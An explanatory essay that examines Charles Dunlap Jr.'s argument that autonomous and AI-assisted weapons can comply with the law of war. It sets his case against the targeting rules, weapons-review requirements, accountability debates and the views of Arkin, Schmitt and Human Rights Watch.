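# Charles Dunlap Jr.'s argument that military AI can improve compliance with the law of war

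## What does the law of war require, and where does AI enter?

Charles J. Dunlap Jr., a retired US Air Force major general and law professor, argues that the existing law of war can govern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on. He spent 34 years as a military lawyer, ending as the Air Force's deputy judge advocate general, and moved to Duke in 2010. His faculty page, Duke Law School's *Major General Charles J. Dunlap, Jr. USAF (Ret.)*, lists him as a professor of the practice of law and executive director of the school's Center on Law, Ethics and National Security. In *Autonomous weapons and the law*, a 2018 post on his Duke University blog, he called efforts to ban these weapons "profoundly ill-conceived and, frankly, pointless". The campaign for a ban had been running since around the time of a 2012 Human Rights Watch report.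 Dunlap instead wanted engineering and testing standards, so that the machines would comply with the law at least as well as people do. He attributed the bolder idea, that machines might protect civilians better than soldiers can, to "many experts".

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, is the set of rules on how the parties to a conflict may fight. It applies equally to aggressor and defender. It does not forbid all killing of civilians, and much of the argument about military AI depends on this.

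### The targeting rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. To see how they apply, suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store in a former grain warehouse on the edge of a village. Families live in the houses beside it.

The first requirement is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids targeting civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if both its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at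 the time.

A warehouse full of artillery shells passes both parts, but the houses pass neither, even though they stand next to the shells. The commander's information about the warehouse can also go out of date. If the enemy trucked the shells away last week and has no plans to return, the building is a grain warehouse again and no longer a military objective. Article 52 also requires attackers, in cases of doubt, to presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy's military effort.

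Suppose the shells are there. The commander may target the warehouse, but the blast will also reach the houses nearby. The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to estimate both the harm and the advantage before the strike. The harm includes injury or death among the people likely to be at home and probable damage to the houses. It also includes damage from the stored shells going off, since anyone who bombs an ammunition store should foresee that. The advantage depends on what the strike would achieve. Destroying shells meant for an assault tomorrow morning offers a greater advantage than destroying a few crates of rifle rounds far from the front.

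The treaty doesn't specify how many civilian lives a given quantity of shells is worth, and deciding what is "excessive" involves a judgment about values as much as a prediction. A computer can help a great deal with the prediction, for example by estimating how far the fragments will fly or how many people are usually indoors at noon. It is much harder to say whether a computer could also make the value judgment.

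Article 57 requires precautions in attack even when a strike would pass the proportionality test. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods with the aim of avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must give effective warning where circumstances permit. If several targets would offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Our commander might keep a drone over the warehouse for a day, use a smaller bomb, strike while the families are out in the fields, or wait and hit the ammunition trucks on an empty road. A commander who could easily have done one of these things but did not may have broken the law,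 even if the deaths were not excessive.

States generally read "feasible" in that article as what is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. What is practicable depends partly on equipment, so the law can require more of a side with better sensors and faster analysis.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but is not a party to it, because President Reagan declined in 1987 to send it to the Senate for ratification. Israel and Iran are not parties either, which matters for any evidence drawn from their recent wars. States outside a treaty are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, though not every phrase of the treaty articles. For instance, it reads "military objective"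 more broadly than many of its allies do, to include some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort. It also long denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual on this point, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available indicates a military objective.

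### Whose judgment counts

Proportionality has no formula, so the usual standard for judging a commander's decision afterwards is the reasonable military commander. Dunlap takes his account of this standard from an article by the lawyers Ian Henderson and Kate Reece, who conclude that it is the current international standard for assessing the value judgments in a proportionality decision. A civilian who uses the weapon is also judged against someone with the experience and training of a reasonable commander.

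The wording of the proportionality test that lawyers cite most often comes from the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2003 over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. In the passage that Dunlap quotes, the judges said an attack is disproportionate if a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of what he or she knew, "could have expected excessive civilian casualties". They added that some apparently disproportionate attacks may support an inference that the attacker was in fact targeting civilians, which a court has to decide case by case.

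A commander's decision is judged on the information reasonably available to him at the time. If he watched the warehouse for a day, saw that the houses were empty, and struck just as a family came home through a back door that no camera covered, their deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. If he relied on a month-old photograph when a live video feed was available, he can be faulted even if nobody died.

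The standard readily applies to AI because it concerns what a person knew and did. The information available to a commander includes a targeting program's warnings and anything the commander has learned about how often the program errs. Dunlap concludes that an attacker who uses an autonomous weapon unreasonably, and so causes excessive civilian casualties, may be criminally culpable. An unreasonable attack can violate the law of war without being a crime, since a conviction also depends on the attacker's state of mind. The Protocol treats a disproportionate attack as a grave breach, its most serious category of violation, only if the attacker acted wilfully and knew that the harm would be excessive.

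### A lawful weapon and an unlawful attack

Article 36 of the Protocol sets a separate requirement, the weapons review, which applies before a weapon is used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish the results. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has had its own policy of legal review since 1974.

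A weapon can fail the review because a treaty bans it, as with chemical weapons, because it causes unnecessary suffering, or because it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Few weapons fail. But passing the review means only that a weapon has lawful uses, not that any particular strike is lawful. A guided bomb passes easily, yet a commander can still commit a war crime by dropping it on civilians gathered at a village well.

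People on both sides of the autonomous weapons debate tend to confuse these two questions. A machine that would massacre a crowded market is not necessarily unlawful in itself, because it might work well against warships in open water. Likewise, approval for use against warships does not establish that it may be used against the grain warehouse. The distinction hardly matters with an ordinary bomb, since a person picks the target and looks at the surroundings shortly before release. With an autonomous weapon, some of that work happens earlier. If a commander sends one to hunt for ammunition stores across a whole valley for two hours, he has to estimate the likely civilian harm around buildings he has not seen, or rely on the machine to estimate it. The review therefore has to cover how the weapon behaves across the settings where its users intend to send it, which is a far bigger job than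 checking where a bomb lands.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in a briefing for members of Congress. The usual reference point is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 but may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version.

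Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive does not prohibit any of the three. Its central requirement is that designers leave room for the people who command and operate the weapons to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, notes that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting.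 The duty to follow the law of war is firmer, and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's own report on the revision, lists it among the obligations of anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons.

Weapons have been autonomous in this sense for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. Once the crew puts it in automatic mode, it searches for, detects and tracks targets, fires, and checks whether it has hit. The gun does this automatically because a sea-skimming missile leaves people only seconds to react. Sailors decide when to switch it on and can shut it off. The legal question is also among the easiest of its kind, because the gun defends a small area of sea and an object approaching the ship at missile speed is very unlikely to be civilian.

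Dunlap calls the Phalanx semi-autonomous because a human supervises it and it attacks only kinds of target that a human has specified. The label looks strained, because the directive's examples of a specific target group, as quoted in Just Security, are things like a "particular formation of enemy tanks", and a missile that nobody aboard has yet noticed is not particular in that way. Operator-supervised autonomy describes the gun better. By calling it semi-autonomous, Dunlap can treat the Phalanx as familiar and keep the word "autonomous" for something new.

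Dunlap's definition of fully autonomous weapons is narrower than the Pentagon's. In the 2018 post he defines them as systems with a "machine-learning" capability built on artificial neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. He wrote that such weapons "do not yet exist". That claim was reasonable in 2018 under his own definition, though it is much less secure now. It would have been doubtful even then under the Pentagon directive's definition, since Israel's Harpy drone had been finding and destroying radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia fielded an attack drone called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly use AI to find, select and strike targets without an operator.

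### Software that advises

Most military AI in the news is of another kind, the decision-support system, which helps people find, rank or assess targets but does not itself fire. In the warehouse case, it might search weeks of drone video and intercepted calls, detect trucks arriving at night, and put the building on a list with a score. An officer reads the list, checks what there is time to check, and orders the strike. An autonomous weapon might contain the same recognition software, but it would fire without anyone reviewing the score and deciding to strike.

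This difference has limited effect on the targeting rules, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack whatever tools are used. It matters more for oversight. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, and a program that only recommends targets is not clearly one. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing that gap by treating the software-run "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The argument has some merit, because an officer who has ten seconds for each name on a list formally makes the decision but may in practice only be approving the software's recommendation.

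This distinction matters most for the evidence, because Dunlap was writing about learning machines that select and attack targets themselves, while the record of recent wars is mostly about software that advises. Just Security describes AI in the Iran war as automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned about people failing to keep up with the machine. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) inside an autonomous weapon.

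Some of that record applies to Dunlap's case. If recognition software mistakes a school for a barracks when advising an officer, we have no reason to expect the same software to do better inside a drone. Evidence about hurried officers approving whatever the screen shows applies less well, because a fully autonomous weapon doesn't need an officer's approval to strike. Part of the advantage Dunlap's experts hope for is freedom from fatigue and rage. That benefit could hardly appear in this record, because decision-support systems still leave decisions to tired and frightened people.

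## Why does Dunlap think machines could follow the law better than soldiers?

On 5 April 2018, Dunlap joined a panel in Washington after a lecture by Mary Ellen O'Connell, a Notre Dame law professor who wants new legal limits on autonomous weapons. Much of the discussion, transcribed in Brookings' *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018), was about keeping humans in meaningful control. Dunlap thought the other speakers had a mistaken view of those humans.

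Dunlap described a video he shows his students, taken from a soldier's helmet camera in Afghanistan. The soldier is trying to draw enemy fire, and when rounds come in, he shoots back "in a general area". Dunlap said this is how things really happen, and that people who imagine soldiers exercising "deliberative compassion" at such moments do not know what real war is about. An autonomous system would not worry about being hit, so it could use force more selectively.

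A soldier may shoot at a whole tree line because he could die if he waits to see who is in it. A machine can wait for a clear view because only equipment would be lost if it were hit, and waiting should spare a farmer sheltering among the trees. But this works only if the machine can tell a rifle from a hoe once it has a clear view.

Dunlap's point about fear also leaves a gap, because someone steering a robot from a trailer a thousand miles away has no fear of being hit either. Fear is a good reason to take soldiers out of the line of fire, but remote control already does that and leaves a person making the decision. Fatigue and anger are better arguments for autonomy itself. O'Connell, summarising supporters' case, noted that a drone's remote operator can still tire, lose his temper or want revenge. Dunlap mentioned fatigue and "nefarious emotions" in his Duke University post, but as part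 of the experts' case, along with the hope of better sensors. Human Rights Watch, which calls for a ban in *Mind the Gap* (2015), accepts that fear and anger would not sway a machine, but adds that a machine would also lack compassion, which it considers a key safeguard for civilians.

The evidence on fatigue in Dunlap's post is weak. He quoted John Allen, a retired Marine general, and a co-author, who wrote that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had shown that low glucose could make judges decide appeals incorrectly. Kahneman popularised the finding, which comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and two colleagues. In that study, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost nothing before a meal break, then recovered. The study did not measure anyone's glucose or establish that any ruling was wrong. Keren Weinshall-Margel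 and John Shapard soon objected that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team maintained that the effect survived this objection. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that part of the drop could appear if judges avoided starting long cases just before lunch, since favourable rulings take longer. Exhausted people do make mistakes, but the study can't be used to estimate how many civilian deaths fatigue causes or how many a machine would prevent.

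### A duty to use the machine

Dunlap's strongest claim at Brookings was that "at some future point" it may be "unethical and even illegal" not to use an autonomous weapon. He cited Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which he said requires commanders to use whatever means will best protect civilians. The duty he had in mind is in Article 57, which requires only feasible precautions and so is much weaker than a duty to use the most protective weapon there is.

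The commander in the grain warehouse example might have two ways to destroy the ammunition store. A crewed aircraft could bomb it, and his staff expect that to kill six civilians, a figure that already allows for the pilot's mistakes. Or an autonomous drone could find the building by itself and set off a smaller charge, with two expected civilian deaths. Both attacks would gain the same military advantage, and neither death toll would be excessive.

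If the figure of two deaths comes from good tests in similar villages, and the drone is fuelled and available, Article 57 requires the commander to send it. Bombing would break the law, even though six deaths would have passed the proportionality test. Dunlap has this situation in mind, and he is right about it. The commander has no such duty if the only drone is protecting a field hospital or can't arrive before the enemy moves the shells. Nor does he have one if the army never bought such drones, because on the usual reading a commander must choose well among the means he has, and no rule obliges his government to buy better ones.

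Now suppose the estimate of two deaths comes from a few trials on an empty desert range, where the drone never picked the wrong building. In the village, it might hit a crowded house by mistake and kill 40 people. If the chance of this is *p*, the expected number of deaths is 2(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 2 + 38*p*. At an error rate of 1%, the drone's expected toll is 2.4 deaths, still far fewer than the aircraft's. The two tolls are equal at an error rate of about 10.5%. At 20%, the drone's expected toll rises to 9.6, and the commander should send the pilot.

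A commander who doesn't know whether the error rate is 1% or 20% can't tell which option is safer, so a duty to choose the safer one can't require him to send the drone. Even the 10.5% threshold is too favorable to the drone, because hitting the wrong house also leaves the shells intact, so the two options would no longer offer the same advantage.

Testing could partly settle the matter. If the drone picked no wrong buildings in 27 independent trials, the commander could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 10.5%. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1%, he would need 299 trials without an error. Running that many trials is possible, but it is hard to make them resemble the village, with its smoke, its parked trucks and an enemy who wants the drone to hit the wrong house.

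### What the tests would have to show

Dunlap supports these weapons only under fairly strict conditions. He told the Brookings audience that if developers cannot reliably say a weapon will operate lawfully and as intended, "then we can't field it", and that some versions may never qualify. He wanted agreed norms for testing, so that a commander has a reasonable basis to believe that the weapon will do what he expects and comply with the law of war in the specific instance where he uses it. He also wanted the work to start at the design stage, with lawyers who understand the technology.

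His account of the engineering was weaker. He suggested that designers would have to build the law into the "nodes" of a neural network so that it could not learn to do something unwanted, and admitted that he was not enough of a technologist to have all the answers. Engineers normally shape a network's behaviour through training examples and feedback, rather than by installing rules in individual nodes. They also put separate software limits around the network and then check what it does. His demand for testing is therefore more important, because nobody can tell from the design alone whether a system will comply with the law.

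When asked about proportionality, Dunlap answered that an AI system must meet the reasonable military commander standard. (The transcript prints the answer under the moderator's name, but the moderator had just handed the question to Dunlap.) Developers would have to test the system in "scenario after scenario" until they knew that it was "at least as good, if not better" than a human making the same judgment.

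The reasonable commander is a legal standard, and the soldier in the helmet video may well fall short of it. If soldiers in firefights often shoot without adequate checks, a machine could match them and still break the law. Dunlap relies on comparing the machine to a frightened soldier to make it look good, but a lawful machine has to meet the stricter standard of the reasonable commander.

Dunlap's test also requires only that a machine be "at least as good", not better. If the drone and the aircraft would each kill six villagers, the drone passes, and an army might reasonably prefer it because no pilot is at risk. But the villagers gain nothing, and Article 57 gives the commander no reason to choose the drone. Parity is enough to permit fielding a machine, but the duty to use one arises only when it is better. Dunlap insists on parity and treats superiority as a future possibility.

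An average also may not show how errors are distributed. A hundred drones with the same software may all misread the same kind of roof on the same day, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary by person and by day. Testers would need to look for the worst cases as well as count the total errors.

Human Rights Watch doubts that scenario testing can work for proportionality, because a small change in the facts can change the lawful answer and the number of possible situations is endless. This objection is stronger against a machine that follows pre-programmed rules than against one that learns from examples and generalises, but a learning system can go wrong without warning when it generalises to a new case. At a May 2025 symposium described in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, many of the scientists and technologists acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future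 autonomous weapons would arrive at lethal decisions. Dunlap's test concerns what a weapon does, so it does not strictly require that understanding. But without it, testers have less reason to trust a weapon in a situation they never tried.

Another difficulty is that Dunlap expected these machines to "continue to learn and adjust". If a drone keeps learning after testing, the system used in combat is no longer the one that was tested. Its makers could freeze the software before deployment and repeat the tests after each update, which fits Dunlap's remark that testing must be iterative.

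Dunlap hoped that industry would do much of the work of finding ways to check learning machines. In the Duke University post, he predicted that these machines would be used in all kinds of civilian products, that companies would need rigorous ways of checking them, and that the threat of lawsuits would put pressure on companies that were slow to act. Some of those methods should carry over to weapons, but the legal pressure mostly won't. Human Rights Watch points out that American law largely shields contractors who build a weapon to government specifications, and bars civil claims over acts committed in wartime. Civilian products also seldom face an opponent who is trying to fool them.

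In the same week as the Washington panel, Dunlap debated Rebecca Crootof at Yale Law School on whether existing law is sufficient for "killer robots". She had argued that none of the usual analogies for autonomous weapons, such as existing weapons, child soldiers and animals used in war, is adequate. But Dunlap wrote afterwards that it became clear during the debate that she was not proposing to abandon the law of war. By his account, she wanted norms for testing and evaluation, and clearer rules on what a state owes when its weapon causes unintended harm. He found "much agreement" with that. At Brookings he said that the rules on state responsibility might need a "tweak".

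So his claim that existing law is enough is more modest than it first sounds. He told the panel that the world needs a new norm on testing, though not a treaty. In the post he also saw almost "universal consensus" that existing law can accommodate autonomous weapons, a claim that would be hard to maintain today. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality: The Need for Regulation*, Martin (2025) considers whether the law of war itself needs modifying for these weapons.

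### The case against a ban

Dunlap has long preferred strict compliance with general rules to bans on particular technologies, because a ban reflects a "snapshot" of what a technology can do at one moment. His example is the 1995 agreement among states to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. He recalled supporters arguing that a blinded person has no life left. But a soldier may lawfully burn an enemy to death, and by 2018 researchers at Duke were developing bionic eyes.

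The comparison with burning is the stronger part of this argument because it shows how a ban can rule out one injury and leave a worse one lawful. The bionic eye is weaker support, since even if medicine one day cured blindness, an outdated ban would do little harm unless the banned lasers would have replaced something deadlier. Opponents of autonomous weapons draw the opposite lesson from the same treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists a 2015 report that presents the laser ban as a model for prohibiting killer robots, because states acted before the weapon was in use.

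Dunlap objected to the idea of banning only offensive autonomous weapons. He called the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons a "false dichotomy" and asked which kind a policeman's pistol is. The Swiss Guards protect the Pope with the same MP5 submachine gun that special forces carry on raids. He is right that the hardware seldom settles whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. O'Connell replied that the law already separates aggression from self-defence, but those rules cover when a state may go to war, and an engineer could not use them to decide what to build.

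Dunlap's broader point is that a law-abiding army does not make civilians safe by giving up a weapon. Others will acquire it, and sometimes only force will stop them from using it on the innocent. He calls this the moral hazard of inaction. He doubted that a treaty would restrain them, noting that China had declined to clarify how the law on the use of force applies to cyber warfare, and that Russia's top general had spoken of destroying an enemy's economy and state administration at once. But a government that ignores a ban will probably ignore distinction and proportionality too, so Dunlap's approach has the same problem as a treaty. His better reply is that a ban would bind only the armies most likely to test their weapons properly.

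Human Rights Watch answers this well with the example of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Before the 2008 treaty against them, defenders said that armies could lawfully use them on a target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. A drone that passed its tests for open country might likewise be used over a town when a war was going badly. Dunlap's rule would forbid this, because the commander would have no reasonable basis for trusting the drone there, but the cluster munitions record suggests that some commanders would do it anyway.

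Dunlap's last reason is speed. In the Duke University post, he argued that armies would be unable to resist the advantage of "hyperwar", fighting in which machines make decisions faster than people can. He cited James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who expected that adversaries might let machines decide even if America tried to keep a person involved. Dunlap concluded that autonomous weapons are "inevitable".

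Dunlap's argument from speed is in tension with the rest of his case. He expects fearless machines to protect civilians because they can wait and look before firing. In a hyperwar they could not wait, because the enemy's machines would fire first. Even though drones have no fear, a commander would not want to lose hundreds of expensive ones. Armies would therefore face pressure to set their weapons to fire on weaker evidence. The argument from speed may well explain why these weapons will spread, but it does not show that they would be good for civilians.

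### Who answers when the machine is wrong?

Suppose the drone hits a wedding party. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* that probably nobody could be convicted. The drone has no intentions, and a court cannot punish it. The commander did not order an attack on a wedding, so he is directly responsible only if he launched the drone intending to commit a crime.

The doctrine of command responsibility also makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch found that the doctrine is poorly suited to machines. It requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. The commander must have known of the danger or had alarming information about it. He must also have had effective control, which he may lack if the drone acts in a fraction of a second or loses its radio link. The organisation concluded that only a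 ban would close this accountability gap.

*Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?* (Dunlap, 2016) replied that no one can "guarantee" accountability for any weapon, but that the law has sufficient tools to impose it where appropriate. Autonomous weapons, it argued, are subject to the same rules as other weapons. Dunlap held that whoever activates the weapon must have a reasonable understanding of it and be able to anticipate that it will comply with the law in the circumstances. He added in 2018 that a weapon can be lawful even when prosecutors could not convict an individual for what it does. Bombs already go astray because of faulty fuses, and sometimes nobody is to blame.

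Dunlap is right on the narrow legal question, because a weapons review does not consider the chance of a conviction. But a faulty targeting program selects the wrong people, and may do so repeatedly, whereas a faulty fuse makes a bomb go off in the wrong way. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, accepts that the accountability gap exists but does not treat it as a reason for a ban. She expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations that no human intended or recklessly risked, such as sinking a cruise ship or downing a passenger jet, and thinks no one should face criminal liability in such cases. She proposes something closer to the law of civil wrongs, with states paying for the harm.

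Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, found a more specific weakness, which Dunlap described in the Duke University post. Many of these cases will involve a reckless commander who knew the drone might well hit civilians and launched it anyway, and international criminal law has never developed a coherent way to prosecute recklessness. Dunlap did not dispute this, but answered that commanders who fail to act "reasonably" could also be held accountable, which might reduce or even remove Ohlin's worry.

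Someone can act unreasonably through carelessness, without noticing the danger, and that is a lesser fault than recklessness. If international courts struggle to convict a commander who saw the risk and ignored it, they will hardly find it easier to convict one who never thought about it. National military law is more promising. American courts-martial, for example, can punish a negligent failure of duty, though this depends on an army's willingness to prosecute its own officers.

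Dunlap's emphasis on testing also makes it harder to hold a commander responsible for violations, because a commander who relies on a favourable test report has usually acted reasonably. If the report was poor, the fault lies with whoever approved the weapon. Roff (2022) proposes "acquisition accountability", under which the officials who reviewed the weapon would face criminal liability instead of the commander if the later violations were objectively foreseeable. That would give Dunlap's testers a strong personal reason to be careful.

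Machines may also leave better evidence than soldiers. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon study centre in Hawaii, notes that AI systems can record what information they considered and which options they rejected, whereas a frightened soldier has only his memory. Such records could help settle whether one robot's error puts commanders on notice about others of the same make, a question Human Rights Watch left open. If the wedding strike can be traced through the log to software that every drone in the fleet shares, a commander who has read the findings and launches another drone with the same software cannot claim he had no warning.

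## How does his case differ from those of Arkin and Schmitt?

Dunlap credited "many experts" with the idea that machines might protect civilians better than soldiers do, while Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asserted it himself. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin wrote that no robot would be perfectly ethical in battle, but that he was "convinced that they can perform more ethically than human soldiers". He also tried to design such a robot, partly with money from the US Army Research Office.

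### A robot that can refuse to fire

Arkin and Dunlap both argue that a robot has no need to protect itself and feels no anger. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that sees through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster. A robot working alongside soldiers might also deter crimes by recording and reporting them, though an unarmed robot could do this just as well.

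Another of his reasons is "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. A machine in charge would not have misread the altitude, but it might still have fired, because a climbing plane is not necessarily an airliner. An alarm alerting the crew to their mistake might have helped as much.

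Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from an Army mental-health team's 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

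This is better evidence than Dunlap's helmet video, and the link with anger supports Arkin's argument. But the survey covers only attitudes, property damage and kicking. It doesn't show how many civilians the troops killed unlawfully, or how many of those deaths anger caused. Many civilian deaths have a different cause. *Beyond the Ban*, by the legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghan war to misidentification. The figure presumably covers only casualties that US forces caused, since insurgents caused most of the total. A calm robot would prevent those casualties only if it were also better than soldiers at recognising people.

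Arkin's design centres on the ethical governor, a software component that sits between the robot's choice of an attack and its weapon. He set it out in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Suppose a drone carrying the governor has found the ammunition store in the grain warehouse. The governor would work through these steps:

1. It checks the attack against encoded prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the army's own rules of engagement. These might rule out hospitals, schools and certain map coordinates. A single violation blocks the attack.
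2. It looks for a positive instruction to attack this kind of target in this place. The drone may not fire merely because nothing forbids it.
3. It compares the available weapons and ways of aiming them, and estimates the civilian harm from each. It looks for an option that would destroy the store with the least harm, and rejects any option whose harm exceeds what the target's military importance allows.
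4. If an option survives, the governor gives permission to fire. Otherwise the weapon stays locked.

A human operator could override a refusal, but the system would warn that a war crime might follow. A separate component, the ethical adaptor, would restrict the robot's weapons after an attack did more harm than expected. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, a later article supporting Arkin, mistakenly attributes the governor's function to the adaptor, but it correctly describes the important feature, which is that the robot does not fire in cases of doubt.

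The same article argues that a drone built this way would not have attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which an American gunship destroyed in 2015. That claim is too confident, because the drone might also have lacked the information that the gunship's crew lacked. American investigators found that the crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. If nobody had loaded the list into the drone, the governor would have had no coordinates to check, and the hospital's safety would have depended on the drone recognising it.

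Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and tested it only in simulation. Nobody is publicly known to have tried it in combat. In one scenario, Taliban fighters gather at a cemetery for a funeral, and the governor blocks an attack. This reproduces restraint that people had already shown in a similar episode in 2006, when American officers watched such a gathering through a drone's camera and held their fire. The scenario also tests how the governor applies rules more than how well the robot identifies what it sees, since a ban on attacking cemeteries works only once the robot has recognised a cemetery. Arkin listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, along with turning treaties into a form that a machine can use.

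By 2013, Arkin had narrowed his position. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he still expected robots to outperform soldiers eventually, but "not soon and not easily". He wanted to use them only alongside human troops, in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, and did not propose them for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. He called a ban premature but supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. In 2019, he joined a group that proposed a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. The group included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons. Dunlap would also keep an untested weapon out of service, but he did not ask for a moratorium.

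### Schmitt's answer to "Losing Humanity"

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, wanted to refute the legal case for a ban, so he did not need to show that robots would behave better than soldiers. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) had argued that robots could not follow the law of war because they lacked human judgment. For example, a soldier must understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter.

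In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) replied that the organisation had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. His example was the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities in the 1991 Gulf War. Those attacks were unlawful because the missile was too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably. But the missile itself was lawful, because an army could aim it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, even a robot that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert.

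Schmitt is right about the law, but he concedes a good deal. He accepts that a weapon designed for use against people in cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and that a weapon meant for empty places must be able to stay inside them. So he and Human Rights Watch agree that it would be unlawful to use a robot in a crowded street if it cannot recognise civilians. They disagree about whether engineers can build a robot that does recognise them, and whether armies will keep robots that don't in empty places.

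His answer about intentions is weaker. He noted that pilots already fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see, and that a close look doesn't always help. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, misidentified them as Iraqi and shot them down. These cases show that people can kill lawfully without reading intentions and can misidentify what they see, but not how a robot should treat a man running towards a checkpoint, whose intentions may decide whether it can lawfully shoot him.

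Human Rights Watch also invoked the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Schmitt replied that the clause applies only where treaties leave a gap, and that few gaps remain.

Schmitt developed his views on uncertainty with Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lawyer. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, start from the rule that attackers must, when in doubt, presume a person to be a civilian. On their reading, an attacker must hold fire when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances, but slight doubt does not trigger the presumption.

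A machine could apply this by using sensor readings to estimate the probability that a person is a combatant. The estimate would fall if the figure were the size of a child and rise if it fired a rifle. The weapon would hold its fire below a threshold that people had set, and they might set it lower in the middle of a battle than in a quiet district. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that reliable software of this kind would be very hard to write. A robot has one advantage, since it could wait until someone shot at it before firing.

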